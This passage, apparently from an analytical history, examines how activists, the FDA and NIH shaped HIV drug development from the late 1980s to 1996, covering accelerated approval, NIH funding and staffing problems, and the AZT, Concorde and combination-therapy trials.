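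Expanded access, which activists called the parallel track, went further by letting companies supply a drug to patients who were unable to join the later trials, while those trials continued. A first-phase trial had to provide basic evidence of safety first. The first large programme began in 1989, after national pressure from activists, and supplied 16,000 people with ddI (didanosine), a second antiretroviral drug, up to two years before the FDA approved it.

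How much researchers learned from such a programme depended on its design. Since everyone received the drug, researchers had no comparison group to show whether it worked. But when Bristol-Myers supplied d4T (stavudine) to 27,000 people, it assigned them at random to one of two doses and found that the lower one was safer. Harrington came to believe that a much larger ddI trial would have been better than a small trial plus a parallel track. It could have given patients access and shown within six months, instead of three years, whether the drug helped.

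Companies didn't have to cooperate. Hoffmann-La Roche refused to open a timely programme for ddC (zalcitabine), so underground laboratories made the drug, and by one estimate as many as 10,000 Americans were taking it by late 1991. When Roche sent samples of these pills to the FDA, the agency found that some contained no ddC and others contained ten times the recommended dose.

### Accelerated approval

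Expanded access left a drug unapproved, so companies couldn't sell it and insurers usually wouldn't pay for it. San Francisco activists therefore proposed that the FDA approve drugs conditionally. The resulting procedure, accelerated approval, lets a company sell a drug based on its effect on a surrogate marker while the company finishes the trials that measure illness or death. The marker has to be reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients.

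Everyone agreed that patients with low CD4 counts tended to do worse, but Susan Ellenberg, a statistician at NIAID, pointed out that this did not make the count a good measure of whether a drug worked. A drug might help in a way that the count didn't capture, or it might raise the count without preventing illness. Similarly, certain heart drugs had corrected irregular heartbeats but turned out to triple the risk of sudden death from cardiac arrest. In early 1991 a Harvard statistician, Anastasios Tsiatis, showed the FDA's advisers a new analysis of the first placebo trial of AZT. Patients whose CD4 counts rose had done better, but AZT had helped more than the rise could explain.

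Delaney argued that the marker only had to predict a worthwhile part of the benefit, since fewer and fewer patients would stay in trials that waited for deaths. The FDA approved ddI in 1991 on this kind of evidence. Patients who switched from AZT to ddI gained about 15 CD4 cells in eight weeks, while those who stayed on AZT lost cells. A year later the same trial confirmed a modest clinical benefit. The agency published its final rules for accelerated approval in December 1992.

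The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Vice President Quayle's council on competitiveness also wanted the FDA to approve drugs sooner, as part of a wider campaign for deregulation. Waxman, usually an ally of gay activists, feared that companies would sell drugs that did not meet the old standards of safety and effectiveness. It is therefore uncertain how much the reform depended on ACT UP and Project Inform, though they gave it a moral authority that the drug industry couldn't have supplied.

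### How much time the faster reviews saved

The FDA also began deciding applications much faster. It approved saquinavir after 97 days and indinavir after 42. It approved ritonavir on 1 March 1996, the day after its advisory committee considered the drug. Even if each review had otherwise taken a year, the faster decisions saved less than a year per drug, but that was a large gain in an epidemic killing tens of thousands of Americans a year.

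Accelerated approval also saved time, by letting a company apply before it had clinical results. It saved about a year for ddI and about five months for saquinavir, because Roche reported in May 1996 that saquinavir prolonged survival. It saved no time for ritonavir, because Abbott already had evidence that the drug reduced deaths and the FDA gave it full approval.

These reforms shortened the last stages of drug development but could not speed up the discovery of a protease inhibitor, except perhaps by encouraging companies to invest. Some activists argued that quicker approval would attract small companies that couldn't afford long trials. TAG replied that it might just as easily reward companies for producing additional mediocre drugs of the AZT type.

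### The saquinavir dispute of 1994

By 1994 the activists who had won these reforms disagreed about how to use them. In May, results came out from the trial that Harrington had questioned. In it, 302 people who had already taken AZT received one of three treatments: AZT with ddC, AZT with saquinavir, or all three drugs together. After 24 weeks the three-drug group had the best CD4 counts and viral measurements, but the trial was too small to show whether patients stayed healthier or lived longer. Roche began discussing accelerated approval with the FDA.

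On 16 June TAG and three allied groups asked the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, not to invite the application yet. They argued that too few people had taken saquinavir for long enough to establish its safety, and that Roche's planned follow-up trials were too small. The company had also failed to complete the studies it had promised when the FDA approved ddC. The groups also argued that a weak standard for the first protease inhibitor would become the standard for all of them. TAG proposed a large, simple trial comparing two doses of saquinavir with placebo in people with CD4 counts below 500. Participants could take any approved reverse transcriptase inhibitors, and a separate programme would supply saquinavir to the sickest patients.

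Roche faxed the letter to activist groups across the country, and many were furious. Project Inform gathered support for a statement defending accelerated approval, and more than 40 groups presented their positions to the FDA's advisers that September. Brenda Lein of Project Inform said she answered calls from people who wanted the drugs, and suggested that the New Yorkers had lost touch with such patients. G'dali Braverman of ACT UP's San Francisco branch thought some activists had started to think like scientists and forgotten that patients needed an option immediately. TAG's members, several of whom had HIV themselves, answered that patients also needed to know whether a drug worked. They said they supported accelerated approval, provided that companies did what they had promised in return.

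Kessler kept the policy. The FDA also held back on saquinavir, because only 99 people had taken the three-drug combination, safety data were scarce and only one small late-stage trial was under way. These reasons were close to TAG's objections, but the agency could have reached them by itself.

Harrington claims that Roche responded by doubling one of its main trials. According to his own documents, the planned trial in untreated patients grew from 1,800 to 3,300 people, while the one in patients who had already taken AZT shrank from 1,200 to about 900. TAG doubted that the smaller trial would show a clear benefit, but it produced the survival result of May 1996.

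Harrington argues that approving saquinavir in 1994 would have led thousands of people to take an inadequate dose, develop resistance, and then fail to benefit from the stronger drugs of 1996. A later trial gives this some support. When people who had taken saquinavir for about two years switched to indinavir, their viral load fell by roughly three quarters in eight weeks, a smaller drop than in other trials of protease inhibitors. But saquinavir did prolong some lives, and patients close to death in 1994 could not wait for indinavir. Delaying approval probably helped healthier patients but did some harm to the sickest, so neither side could persuade the other by appealing to the interests of people with AIDS.

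TAG had more success with Abbott, which tested ritonavir using the design TAG had recommended. About 1,090 patients with advanced disease received either ritonavir or a placebo, and all could also take other approved drugs. Within about six months, 8.4 per cent of the placebo group had died, compared with 4.8 per cent of those on ritonavir. TAG had asked for a trial that would show quickly whether a protease inhibitor kept people alive, and Abbott's did so before the drug went on sale.

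## How well the research agencies used a rapidly growing budget

To turn new money into good research, an agency needs staff to award and supervise grants, scientists who can do the work, proposals worth funding, and laboratories. NIH was short of all four when its AIDS budget began to surge in fiscal year 1986. Good proposals arrived within two or three years, but the shortages of staff and laboratory space lasted until about 1990.

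Most of the evidence comes from a 1991 review by the Institute of Medicine, which NIH had requested. According to the review's introduction, published by the National Academies, the committee studied management and resources and decided against evaluating the scientific agenda in detail. The review is therefore better evidence of how well NIH ran its programme than of how good the science was.

### Staff and space

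In January 1986 NIAID set up a Division of AIDS to run its AIDS research outside NIH's own laboratories, including the new trials network. The Institute of Medicine reports the division's spending and staff for the first three years.

| Fiscal year | Programmes ($ million) | Staff | $ million per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 52.3 | 4 | 13.1 |
| 1987 | 129.6 | 13 | 10.0 |
| 1988 | 203.2 | 42 | 4.8 |

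Staff typically worked 80 hours a week, and a third of them left each year. The workload also delayed the research projects. Most of the division's money went into contracts and cooperative agreements (awards in which agency staff help to direct the project), which need more supervision than ordinary grants. Yet in 1986 NIH spent only 1.5 per cent of its AIDS budget on managing outside research, compared with 4.0 per cent of the rest of its budget.

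NIH was short of AIDS staff mainly because of a federal limit on hiring. Congress voted the money, but the Office of Management and Budget, which works for the President, capped the number of people each department could employ. NIH filled 537 of the 544 AIDS posts it was allowed in 1988 and 763 of 780 in 1989, which suggests that the cap limited staffing more than any lack of candidates did. Recruitment was still difficult, since a senior appointment took an average of 8.5 months to process and NIH's senior doctors earned about half as much as their peers in medical schools. In January 1990, the budget office raised that year's cap on AIDS staff from 887 to 1,072.

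NIH was short of space for about as long. Its AIDS laboratories and offices occupied 109,000 square feet in July 1988 and 226,000 in March 1990, still below the 309,000 it had planned. A shortage of staff could also make the shortage of space worse. When NIH's research hospital assigned a new 26-bed unit to AIDS, it could at first staff only 14 of the beds.

### Too few good proposals

NIH normally waits for scientists to propose projects. A panel of outside scientists gives each proposal a score from 100 (best) to 500 (worst), and each institute funds the best ones until its money runs out. This works well when many scientists already study a subject, but in 1981 nobody specialised in AIDS. NCI began preparing a call for proposals after a conference in September 1981 and issued it in August 1982. NIH made the first awards in March 1983.

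Some of the early awards went to weak applications. In 1983, 21 of the 49 AIDS grants from three institutes had scores worse than 200, though the same institutes' cutoffs for other grants ranged from 166 to 195. The figure was 14 of 51 in 1984 and, for two of the institutes, 2 of 27 in 1985. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the problem with ordinary grants was worst before the surge, when NIH had little AIDS money but still too few good applicants for it.

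When the budget began to grow quickly, NIH relied on contracts, in which the agency specifies the work and pays someone to do it.

| Share of budget | AIDS 1985 | AIDS 1986 | AIDS 1987 | AIDS 1988 | AIDS 1990 | Rest of NIH 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 39.1% | 53.4% | 42.9% | 29.4% | 26.7% | 5.5% |
| Research project grants | 28.0% | 18.8% | 30.9% | 40.5% | 39.0% | 59.5% |
| NIH's own laboratories | 25.1% | 20.1% | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.5% | 10.8% |

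Contracts let NIH start large programmes without waiting for scientists to propose them, but the agency has to know what work it wants, which is hard with a new disease.

The shift back to grants after 1986 looks faster in the table than it was. In 1987 NIH converted the trials network's contracts into cooperative agreements, which it counts as research project grants, so part of the shift was only a change of label. The number of traditional investigator-initiated grants, a better measure of the shift, rose from 111 in 1986 to 182 in 1987 and 307 in 1988.

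### How long the recovery took

Unsolicited AIDS applications to NIAID rose from 150 in fiscal year 1987 to more than 400 in 1988, while applications that the institute had solicited fell from 250 to 130. Scores for the unsolicited applications also improved, and by 1989 they were only slightly worse than those in other fields. The median application for an investigator-initiated AIDS grant scored 242, compared with 235 in other fields (lower is better), and the median successful application scored 160, compared with 153.

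Funding began to grow rapidly in October 1985. Unsolicited applications jumped in the fiscal year that began in October 1987, and their scores were close to those of other fields the following year. The number of proposals therefore lagged funding by about two years, and their quality by about three. This is plausible, since a scientist has to learn about the virus, get some first results, write an application and wait for a decision.

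NIH committed $869 million to AIDS in fiscal years 1986 to 1988, 39 per cent of its total for the surge, before the scores had caught up. Much of this money may still have been well spent, though the average dollar probably did more good after 1988. But the later money had less time to affect the treatment of 1996. A four-year project that began in 1989 would have finished in 1993, when the first protease inhibitors were already in trials.

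Review scores are an imperfect measure because they record what reviewers expect of a project, and nobody went back to score the results. NIH also created special panels for AIDS applications, three in 1988 and seven by 1990, and a panel that sees only AIDS proposals may judge them by a different standard. We also can't credit the recovery entirely to money, because scientists knew far more about the virus by 1988 than they had in 1985, which made it easier to think of good experiments.

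In 1988 the researcher Paul Naylor said that AIDS spending was near the most that scientists could use effectively. He may have been right then, but by 1990 a shortage of money was limiting research. Reviewers rated about 37 per cent of AIDS applications as outstanding or excellent, but NIH expected to fund only about 25 per cent of approved applications in 1991. The Institute of Medicine thought that most areas of research could productively use an immediate funding increase of about 25 per cent.

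### What a planner could have done earlier

Hiring the administrators first would have been the easiest improvement. The Office of Technology Assessment called the staff ceilings a special problem in 1985, and in late 1986 a group of NIH's advisers told Congress that new AIDS money would not achieve its purpose without a proportionate increase in staff. The budget office could have raised the ceilings then instead of in 1990. The extra staff would have cost very little compared with the programmes they were supposed to supervise.

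Training was an even clearer omission. In 1987 NIH spent about 0.1 per cent of its AIDS budget on training researchers, compared with 3.9 per cent of the rest of its budget. Training's share of the AIDS budget had reached only 1.0 per cent by 1990, and the Institute of Medicine recommended tripling it. A scientist who began a three-year fellowship in 1985 would have finished in 1988, when NIH had much more money to award.

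Congress could also have ordered faster decisions on AIDS grants before 1988 and paid for the reviewers. With more money, NIH could have leased laboratories sooner. Planners in 1982 had a good excuse for doing none of this, because nobody had isolated the virus and it wasn't clear what kind of scientist to train, but that excuse no longer held by 1985.

### What it costs to move scientists into a new field

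Established scientists can start sooner than trainees, but they are expensive to redirect to new topics. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH data to estimate how scientists respond to funding offered for particular topics, and found that even a small change of direction takes substantial funding. According to the abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers calls a qualitatively small difference, took a fourfold increase in funds, or about $1 million more a year.

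Targeted funding may still be worth the extra cost, because Myers also found that it attracted more productive scientists. The difficulty may lie partly in the terms of agencies' grants. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, wrote that he knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. Funders nearly always expect research and papers in return.

His dollar figure doesn't apply directly to AIDS research. Scientists who already worked on retroviruses didn't have to change their research much, and a deadly epidemic gave people reasons to switch that an ordinary call for proposals does not. But the difficulty of switching fields would help explain why NIH had to solicit so many of its early applications. It also suggests that the agency might have saved time by paying scientists to learn the field before asking them for finished proposals.

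### Whether AIDS displaced other research

The Institute of Medicine found little reason to believe that the AIDS money of the 1980s would otherwise have gone to other diseases. Its interviews at NIH and in Congress indicated that AIDS had a separate budget from at least 1985 until fiscal year 1989. The committee admitted that nobody can know what NIH would have received if AIDS had never happened. But NIH spending on everything except AIDS rose by about 16 per cent between 1981 and 1990, after adjustment for the price of research.

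AIDS research took staff from other work at NIH because the staff ceiling covered the whole agency. Of NIH's 235 AIDS posts in 1986, only 9 were new and 226 came from other programmes. In 1989, half of NCI's 188 AIDS posts had come from its other research. Spending figures alone would not show this loss of staff. But AIDS funds also paid for some basic immunology and molecular biology that was useful to other fields.

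The separation of the budgets weakened in fiscal year 1990, when Congress stopped reserving a fixed sum for AIDS research and expected it to compete with other research. The committee therefore insisted that any further increase be new money. Some AIDS programmes were soon competing with one another as well. According to Gonsalves and Harrington, NIAID halved its pool for basic AIDS grants in 1992 to pay for a new round of awards to the trials network and for research on children that Congress had ordered but not funded.

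### The trials network

NIAID's AIDS Clinical Trials Group was the largest AIDS programme at NIH and took about an eighth of the AIDS budget. By the middle of 1992 it had enrolled 19,330 patients in almost 200 trials, and NIAID expected its total cost since 1986 to reach $465 million by the end of that fiscal year. These figures average roughly $24,000 per patient and just under 100 patients per trial. A small trial can answer some questions, but showing that a drug prolongs life usually takes many more people.

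Critics complained that the network enrolled patients slowly and concentrated too heavily on AZT. NIH accepted at least part of the first complaint. The Institute of Medicine reported in 1991 that the agency planned to write trial protocols and recruit patients faster. A year later NIAID was working on a plan to halve the time it took to write protocols. Gonsalves and Harrington thought that the trials also collected far too much information, most of which nobody used, and that simpler forms would free research nurses for other work.

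The second complaint is harder to judge. The antiretroviral successes that Gonsalves and Harrington credit to the network all involve AZT or drugs of the same type: wider approval of AZT, a halved AZT dose, and evidence for ddI and ddC. But the network tested at least seven other substances and found little or no effect on HIV at the doses used. Its choice of drugs therefore partly reflected how few good candidates existed.

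NIH responded by directing the network towards studies that companies were unlikely to pay for. Gonsalves and Harrington also wanted this. They objected that the public was paying to develop companies' drugs, and argued that companies should help pay for the trials and run the follow-up studies themselves after approval.

### The activists' review of 2,625 awards

For their 1992 critique, Gonsalves and Harrington reviewed summaries of all 2,625 grants and contracts that NIH's AIDS budget supported outside its own laboratories in fiscal year 1991, along with hundreds of internal projects. They found that 18 institutes and other units each ran their own AIDS programmes, with little coordination and no systematic check on results. Several institutes had separate trials networks that hardly communicated with one another. Gonsalves and Harrington also thought that NIH was studying the virus in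 great detail while neglecting how it destroys the immune system.

They proposed that NIH score its researchers on results, such as published papers and patients enrolled, and track long-term survival in the most important trials. They also wanted NIH to fund 40 per cent of applications for investigator-initiated grants.

Gonsalves and Harrington acknowledged that they worked mainly from summaries and had no objective standard for judging a project, and they called their conclusions preliminary. Their evidence for poor coordination is fairly strong, because it depends on who ran what. Their claim that inadequate programmes were "directly due to the funding shortage" is much weaker. The programmes of 1986 to 1988 had rapidly growing budgets but ran into trouble because NIH had too few people to manage them.

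### The Levine report of 1996

Four years later a much larger group came to similar conclusions. The advisory council of NIH's Office of AIDS Research commissioned an outside review of the whole programme, led by Arnold Levine, a Princeton biologist. More than 100 scientists, doctors, company representatives and activists took part. Their report came out on 14 March 1996, the day after the FDA approved indinavir, too late to influence the drugs used in the new treatment.

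According to NIH (1996), the report credited the programme with substantial progress and made 14 main recommendations, among them:

- NIH should double the share of its AIDS budget that supports unsolicited, investigator-initiated research.
- It should combine its adult trials networks into one.
- It should study the human immune system more intensively and build a vaccine programme that crosses institute boundaries.
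- It should define clearly what counts as AIDS research.

The NIH Record (1996), the agency's staff newspaper, quotes Levine as saying that his group wanted new priorities within the existing budget and had not asked for a larger one. In 1991, the Institute of Medicine had also called for more investigator-initiated research. A second review had to repeat the advice five years later, which suggests that the programmes NIH set up in a hurry in 1986 had outlasted the reasons for them.

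The harshest figures come from the group's panel on clinical trials. Spencer Cox, a TAG activist who served on the panel, reported in *OAR Advisory Panel Would Meld 12 Trials Networks into One* that NIH classed about $250 million a year as clinical trials research. The panel judged that only about half of this money went to high-quality research on AIDS treatments. About a quarter went to poorly designed or poorly justified studies, and another quarter to research that had little to do with AIDS. One institute had spent $11 million on a trial of the drug peptide T, and many of the patients dropped out.

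These proportions are rough. Cox had campaigned for reform, and he says NIH's accounts made it hard to tell AIDS trials from other research. The panel also recognised progress, and without a similar review of cancer or heart research we can't tell whether AIDS was unusually wasteful. Still, this was ten years after the surge began, so the waste can't all have been a temporary effect of rapid growth.

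NIH's leaders welcomed the report. Harold Varmus, the NIH director, said that it was clearly time for a review. In June 1996 William Paul, who headed the Office of AIDS Research, presented a plan to carry out the recommendations, including a single network for adult trials that would not be too large to work well. Benowitz reported in *Observers Praise AIDS Report But Foresee Problems In Implementation* that many of those outside NIH who praised the report were wary of its suggestions, and that some preferred to wait and see. Cox wondered whether the institute directors, who were used to running their own networks, could cooperate as the report required.

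## The treatments that failed or disappointed before 1996

Until December 1995, every HIV drug on sale blocked the same enzyme, reverse transcriptase, and none controlled the virus for long. Researchers also tested many substances that never reached the market. A failed drug can still help a later treatment arrive sooner if it gives researchers knowledge they need, so the effect of the funding surge depends partly on what researchers learned from these failures.

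### AZT in people with AIDS

AZT arrived quickly because the compound already existed. In the 1970s, several groups had found compounds that blocked reverse transcriptase in animal retroviruses. These compounds were too toxic for people and didn't work against HIV, but they made the enzyme an obvious target, according to a history of combination treatment by Project Inform founder Delaney, published after his death in 2009. NCI and Burroughs Wellcome could therefore search existing compounds for one that worked.

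Burroughs Wellcome then ran a placebo trial, BW002, in 282 very sick people. Some had AIDS and had so far suffered only *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. Others had advanced AIDS-related complex (ARC), a group of symptoms that often came before AIDS. Participants took 250 milligrams of AZT or a placebo every four hours. The trial was supposed to last 24 weeks but ended early, after 19 people on placebo and 1 on AZT had died. *The efficacy of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987) reports that only 27 participants had completed 24 weeks by then, and some had completed only 8.

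The 19 deaths were 14 per cent of the placebo group, but this understates the patients' risk of dying, because few had been in the trial for the whole period. Adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that 78 per cent of patients would survive 24 weeks on placebo and 98 per cent on AZT, according to Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter. Serious infections also developed in 45 people on placebo and 24 on AZT, and the researchers thought this was the most likely reason for the difference in deaths.

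There were early signs that the benefit might not last. In patients with AIDS, CD4 counts rose at first but returned to their starting level after 12 weeks. The drug also suppressed the bone marrow and caused severe anaemia, as *The toxicity of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987) describes. The researchers claimed a benefit only "over the 8 to 24 weeks of observation", and Delaney writes that deaths among the treated patients rose rapidly after the first 24 weeks.

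### AZT in people without symptoms

AZT could keep dying patients alive for some months, so it seemed possible that it could also keep healthy infected people well for years. NIAID's trials network tested this in ACTG 019, which enrolled 1,338 adults with no symptoms and fewer than 500 CD4 cells. *Zidovudine in asymptomatic human immunodeficiency virus infection* (1990) reports the results after an average of 55 weeks.

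| Treatment | Participants | Developed AIDS | AIDS or advanced ARC, per 100 people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 428 | 33 | 7.6 |
| AZT, 500 mg a day | 453 | 11 | 3.6 |
| AZT, 1,500 mg a day | 457 | 14 | 4.3 |

The lower dose of AZT worked at least as well as the higher one and caused much less damage to the blood. Patients taking 1,500 milligrams a day, the dose used in BW002, had been getting three times as much as they needed.

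The researchers ended the comparison in 1989 and offered AZT to everyone. Over about a year, the drug had prevented AIDS in roughly 5 of every 100 people who took it. The researchers said they didn't yet know whether early treatment would help people live longer. Even so, American guidelines later recommended AZT for everyone without symptoms whose CD4 count was between 200 and 500.

This advice exposed many people to a toxic drug for years. Harrington, an activist, thinks that thousands took AZT too early and developed resistance, and that thousands more suffered side effects for nothing, though some probably benefited for long enough to reach better drugs. These figures are estimates, not counts. But the trial had followed people for only about a year, and the disease usually took much longer to kill them.

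### Concorde

Doctors in Britain, Ireland and France had started a longer trial, Concorde, in October 1988 to test when people without symptoms should start taking AZT. One group received AZT immediately. The other received a placebo and could take AZT once they developed ARC or AIDS. Over three years, 1,749 people joined.

The American results nearly undermined the trial. In October 1989 the organisers decided that doctors could also start AZT in participants whose CD4 counts stayed below 500. They kept the two groups going, however, and followed people for a median of 3.3 years. *Concorde* (1994), the coordinating committee's full report, gives these results:

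| Outcome | Immediate AZT (877 people) | Deferred AZT (872 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Died | 96 | 76 |
| Developed AIDS or died | 176 | 171 |
| Developed ARC or AIDS, or died | 267 | 284 |
| Estimated survival at three years | 92% | 94% |
| Median change in CD4 count at three months | +20 | −9 |
| Stopped the trial drug because of side effects | 99 | 38 |

Early treatment raised CD4 counts, and the difference of about 30 cells between the groups lasted for at least three years. But the treatment didn't help people live longer or avoid AIDS. More people died in the group treated immediately, but that could easily be due to chance. Of the 172 deaths in the trial, 22 were from causes such as overdoses, accidents and cancers that probably had nothing to do with HIV or the drug.

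Geffen and Low report that in a later follow-up of the same people, those who had started AZT early had significantly worse survival, but that the difference disappeared when researchers pooled the data with those from a similar trial. Early AZT probably did little harm to survival on average, but there is no sign that it helped.

Concorde should have detected any substantial benefit from immediate treatment, even though 418 people in the deferred group took AZT at some point, which could have hidden a benefit by making the groups more alike. Before developing ARC or AIDS, the immediate group spent 81 per cent of its time on AZT and the deferred group 16 per cent. The committee calculated that the trial was unlikely to have missed a 22 per cent reduction in AIDS or death. Burroughs Wellcome's parent organisation, the Wellcome Foundation, had supplied the drug and some of the funding, and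 its representatives on the committee declined to endorse the report.

The rest of the money came from British and French public agencies. The best evidence against early AZT therefore came from a trial outside NIH, whose organisers kept going after NIAID's network had stopped its own comparison. The American researchers did continue to follow the ACTG 019 participants and reached a similar conclusion about survival. *Concorde* had more cases of AIDS and death than all other published trials of AZT in people with no symptoms or only early ones, so it carries more weight than any one of them.

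### Why the AZT trials do not contradict one another

The results of the AZT trials BW002, ACTG 019 and Concorde seem to conflict because the trials studied different patients for different lengths of time. All three results make sense if AZT slows the disease for perhaps a year or two and then stops working.

Suppose AZT gives every patient one extra year, whenever they start it. Among patients close to death, a trial lasting a few months finds a dramatic benefit, because some patients on placebo die during the trial while similar patients on AZT survive it. Among infected people who are still healthy, a one-year trial also looks like a success, because fewer people develop AIDS that year on AZT than on placebo. But if the people on placebo can start AZT when they become ill, they get their extra year later, and after several years the two groups have about the same number of deaths.

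The Concorde committee tested this by examining only the first 55 weeks of follow-up in participants who would have qualified for ACTG 019. Of 505 people on immediate AZT, 24 had developed advanced ARC or AIDS or had died, compared with 37 of 509 in the deferred group. This difference could be due to chance, but it was in the same direction as the ACTG 019 result, and it disappeared over the full trial.

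*The duration of zidovudine benefit in persons with asymptomatic HIV infection* reports on 1,565 people in the ACTG 019 trial who were followed for up to four and a half years. AZT (zidovudine) delayed AIDS, but the benefit shrank the longer people took it, and those who started early didn't live longer. Paul Volberding, one of the trial's leaders, said in 1994 that the benefit didn't seem to last beyond one or two years in most people, according to The Pharma Letter's *Zidovudine trial adds nothing new*.

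A smaller trial by the US Department of Veterans Affairs compared early and late AZT in patients who already had some symptoms. *A controlled trial of early versus late treatment with zidovudine* reported 23 deaths in the early group and 20 in the late group after more than two years. *Long-term follow-up of symptomatic HIV-infected patients* reported total deaths of 74 and 73.

Resistance best explains why AZT stopped working. In *Multiple mutations in HIV-1 reverse transcriptase confer high-level resistance to zidovudine (AZT)*, Larder and Kemp (1989) studied virus from patients before and during treatment. They compared the gene for reverse transcriptase, the enzyme AZT targets, in five pairs of sensitive and resistant samples and identified three changes in the enzyme that made the virus resistant.

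The Veterans Affairs follow-up gives this explanation some further support. Patients who had taken AZT for more than 20 months before their first AIDS diagnosis had about twice the risk of death of other patients, as we would expect if the drug no longer worked when they needed it most. But the comparison wasn't randomized, so patients who took AZT for a long time may have differed in other ways. AZT was also a fairly weak drug with serious side effects, so resistance may not fully explain the disappointing results.

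### What Concorde did to trust in CD4 counts

The Concorde committee published its first results in April 1993 and presented a fuller account in Berlin that June. Pink Sheet, covering the Berlin meeting, reported that early AZT raised CD4 counts by an average of 35 cells compared with deferred treatment. Until then, a company might have presented such a rise as evidence that its drug worked, but in this large trial the rise came without any lasting benefit to patients.

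The committee showed that the CD4 count could easily have misled it. When it counted a fall to half the starting CD4 level as a bad outcome, immediate AZT appeared to work. It also reanalysed its data to match a European and Australian trial, which had counted either illness or a fall in the CD4 count to below 350 as a bad outcome. The benefit then became highly significant, although the patients, illnesses and deaths were the same. The committee wrote that if it had treated such measures as fundamental, it might have stopped Concorde early "with a false-positive result".

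Concorde was a large practical example of the problem with CD4 counts that statisticians had already warned about. The committee couldn't explain why the higher counts had not helped patients, but suggested that AZT might move poorly functioning CD4 cells into the blood, or that the increase was too small and brief to help. If the second explanation was right, a drug that produced a much larger and longer-lasting rise might still keep people alive.

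Concorde changed what some researchers and activists would accept as evidence more than it changed drug approval. Harrington says the FDA still approved d4T and 3TC on small, short-term changes in measures such as CD4 counts and weight. But Concorde gave TAG a strong argument for trials that counted illness and deaths. TAG demanded such a trial in the saquinavir dispute of 1994, and Abbott's ritonavir trial met that demand. Concorde also gave researchers more reason to look for a better marker, and viral load eventually became that marker.

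### ddI, ddC and pairs of drugs

ddI and ddC were the next drugs to reach patients, and they had most of AZT's faults. Delaney reports that early studies found them about as active as AZT. Their side effects were different, but at doses high enough for use alone they turned out to be at least as severe. Their benefits also faded as resistance developed. Weichseldorfer, Reitz and Latinovic (2021), in *Past HIV-1 Medications and the Current Status of Combined Antiretroviral Therapy Options*, attribute the failure of the early drugs to achieve lasting control to their similar mechanisms and single target.

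Many doctors expected drugs to work better in combination. Samuel Broder of NCI argued for this at the International AIDS Conference in Montreal in 1989, using childhood leukaemia as his example. Doctors had first treated the disease with one weak and toxic drug, then added a second and a third with different mechanisms, and eventually cured most patients. Several scientists and company executives told Delaney they remembered the speech as an encouragement at a critical time. Trials of AZT with ddI or ddC had already begun.

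The main trials of two drugs gave inconsistent results at first:

| Trial | Patients | Treatments compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTG 155, presented 1993 | 1,001 with advanced disease, already on AZT | AZT, ddC, or both | Little evidence that adding ddC helped |
| CPCRA 007 | Advanced disease, most already treated with AZT | AZT alone or with a second drug | No significant benefit overall, but some benefit in people with little or no previous AZT |
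| ACTG 175, presented 1995 | 2,467 with 200 to 500 CD4 cells, 57% already treated | AZT, ddI, AZT with ddI, or AZT with ddC | AZT alone was the worst treatment |
| Delta, presented 1995 | European and Australian patients, some already treated | AZT alone, with ddI, or with ddC | Combinations improved survival, most clearly in people new to AZT |
| AZT with 3TC, published 1995 | 200 to 500 CD4 cells, little or no previous treatment | AZT, 3TC, or both | Both together improved immune and viral measures most |

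*Combination and monotherapy with zidovudine and zalcitabine* (Fischl, Stanley and colleagues, 1995) describes ACTG 155, a trial in patients who had either symptoms and up to 300 CD4 cells or no symptoms and up to 200. All of them had been taking AZT (zidovudine), so many probably already carried resistant virus. For those patients, adding ddC (zalcitabine) would have been close to taking ddC alone. Harrington calls the trial's presentation in Berlin a "debacle" and the low point of the period.

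*The Latest Trends and Evolution of HIV Medication Management* reports that in CPCRA 007, a trial by a community research programme, two drugs together were no better than AZT alone for most patients, but did help those who had taken little or no AZT before. Whether a combination worked depended partly on which drugs the patient had already taken.

ACTG 175 provided firmer evidence. According to NIAID, doctors ran the trial at 52 sites, and most participants had no symptoms when they joined. Enrollment began in 1991, but the investigators didn't present the results until September 1995, because the trial counted AIDS and death as well as CD4 counts, and relatively healthy people take years to become ill. According to Treatment Action Group's *Conclusions for ACTG 175*, the trial was the first to show that starting treatment at 200 to 500 CD4 cells could delay death.

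Treatment with ddI alone also worked better than AZT alone, and about as well as the combinations, so the results did not prove that two drugs were better than one. The simplest conclusion was that AZT alone was a poor choice. For people who had already taken AZT, switching to ddI or adding it helped, while adding ddC may not have.

The investigators presented their results cautiously, which surprised the Treatment Action Group (TAG). Its newsletter had predicted that they would feel forced to recommend combinations whatever the data showed. TAG's *Despite Pressure to Crown Combo King* praised their balance and accused Delta's British investigators of overselling that trial a week later. Delta was still important because it gave independent evidence that combinations could prolong life.

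AZT with 3TC was the most promising pair. *Treatment with lamivudine, zidovudine, or both in HIV-positive patients* (1995) found that patients tolerated the combination well for a year and that their immune and viral measures improved more than with either drug alone. *Safety and Efficacy of Lamivudine-Zidovudine Combination Therapy in Antiretroviral-Naive Patients* (1996) describes a European trial that compared the pair with AZT alone in another 129 previously untreated patients. The success was surprising because HIV becomes resistant to 3TC very quickly. Delaney explains that the mutation that makes HIV resistant to 3TC also seems to weaken it. Patients could thus get some benefit from a drug even after resistance appeared.

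Combining two drugs that blocked reverse transcriptase worked better than AZT alone, but it usually didn't stop the virus from multiplying. The virus could still become resistant to both drugs, though more slowly. By 1995, many patients had spent years on AZT, and they had the fewest options.

### Candidates that did not become HIV treatments

Researchers, companies and patients also tried substances with quite different mechanisms. Seven of the best known were:

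| Candidate | Idea | Why it looked promising | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suramin | Block reverse transcriptase with an old drug for sleeping sickness | It blocked HIV in the laboratory, and doctors already knew how to give it | It was toxic, sometimes severely, and patients did not improve |
| Dextran sulfate | Stop the virus from attaching to cells | It blocked infection in the laboratory, and doctors in Japan had used it for years for other purposes | The body absorbed almost none of it by mouth, and it was toxic when injected |
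| AL-721 | Use fats from egg yolk to draw cholesterol out of the virus's membrane | It seemed to make the virus less infectious in the laboratory, and it was fairly harmless | Nobody showed that it had a useful effect in patients |
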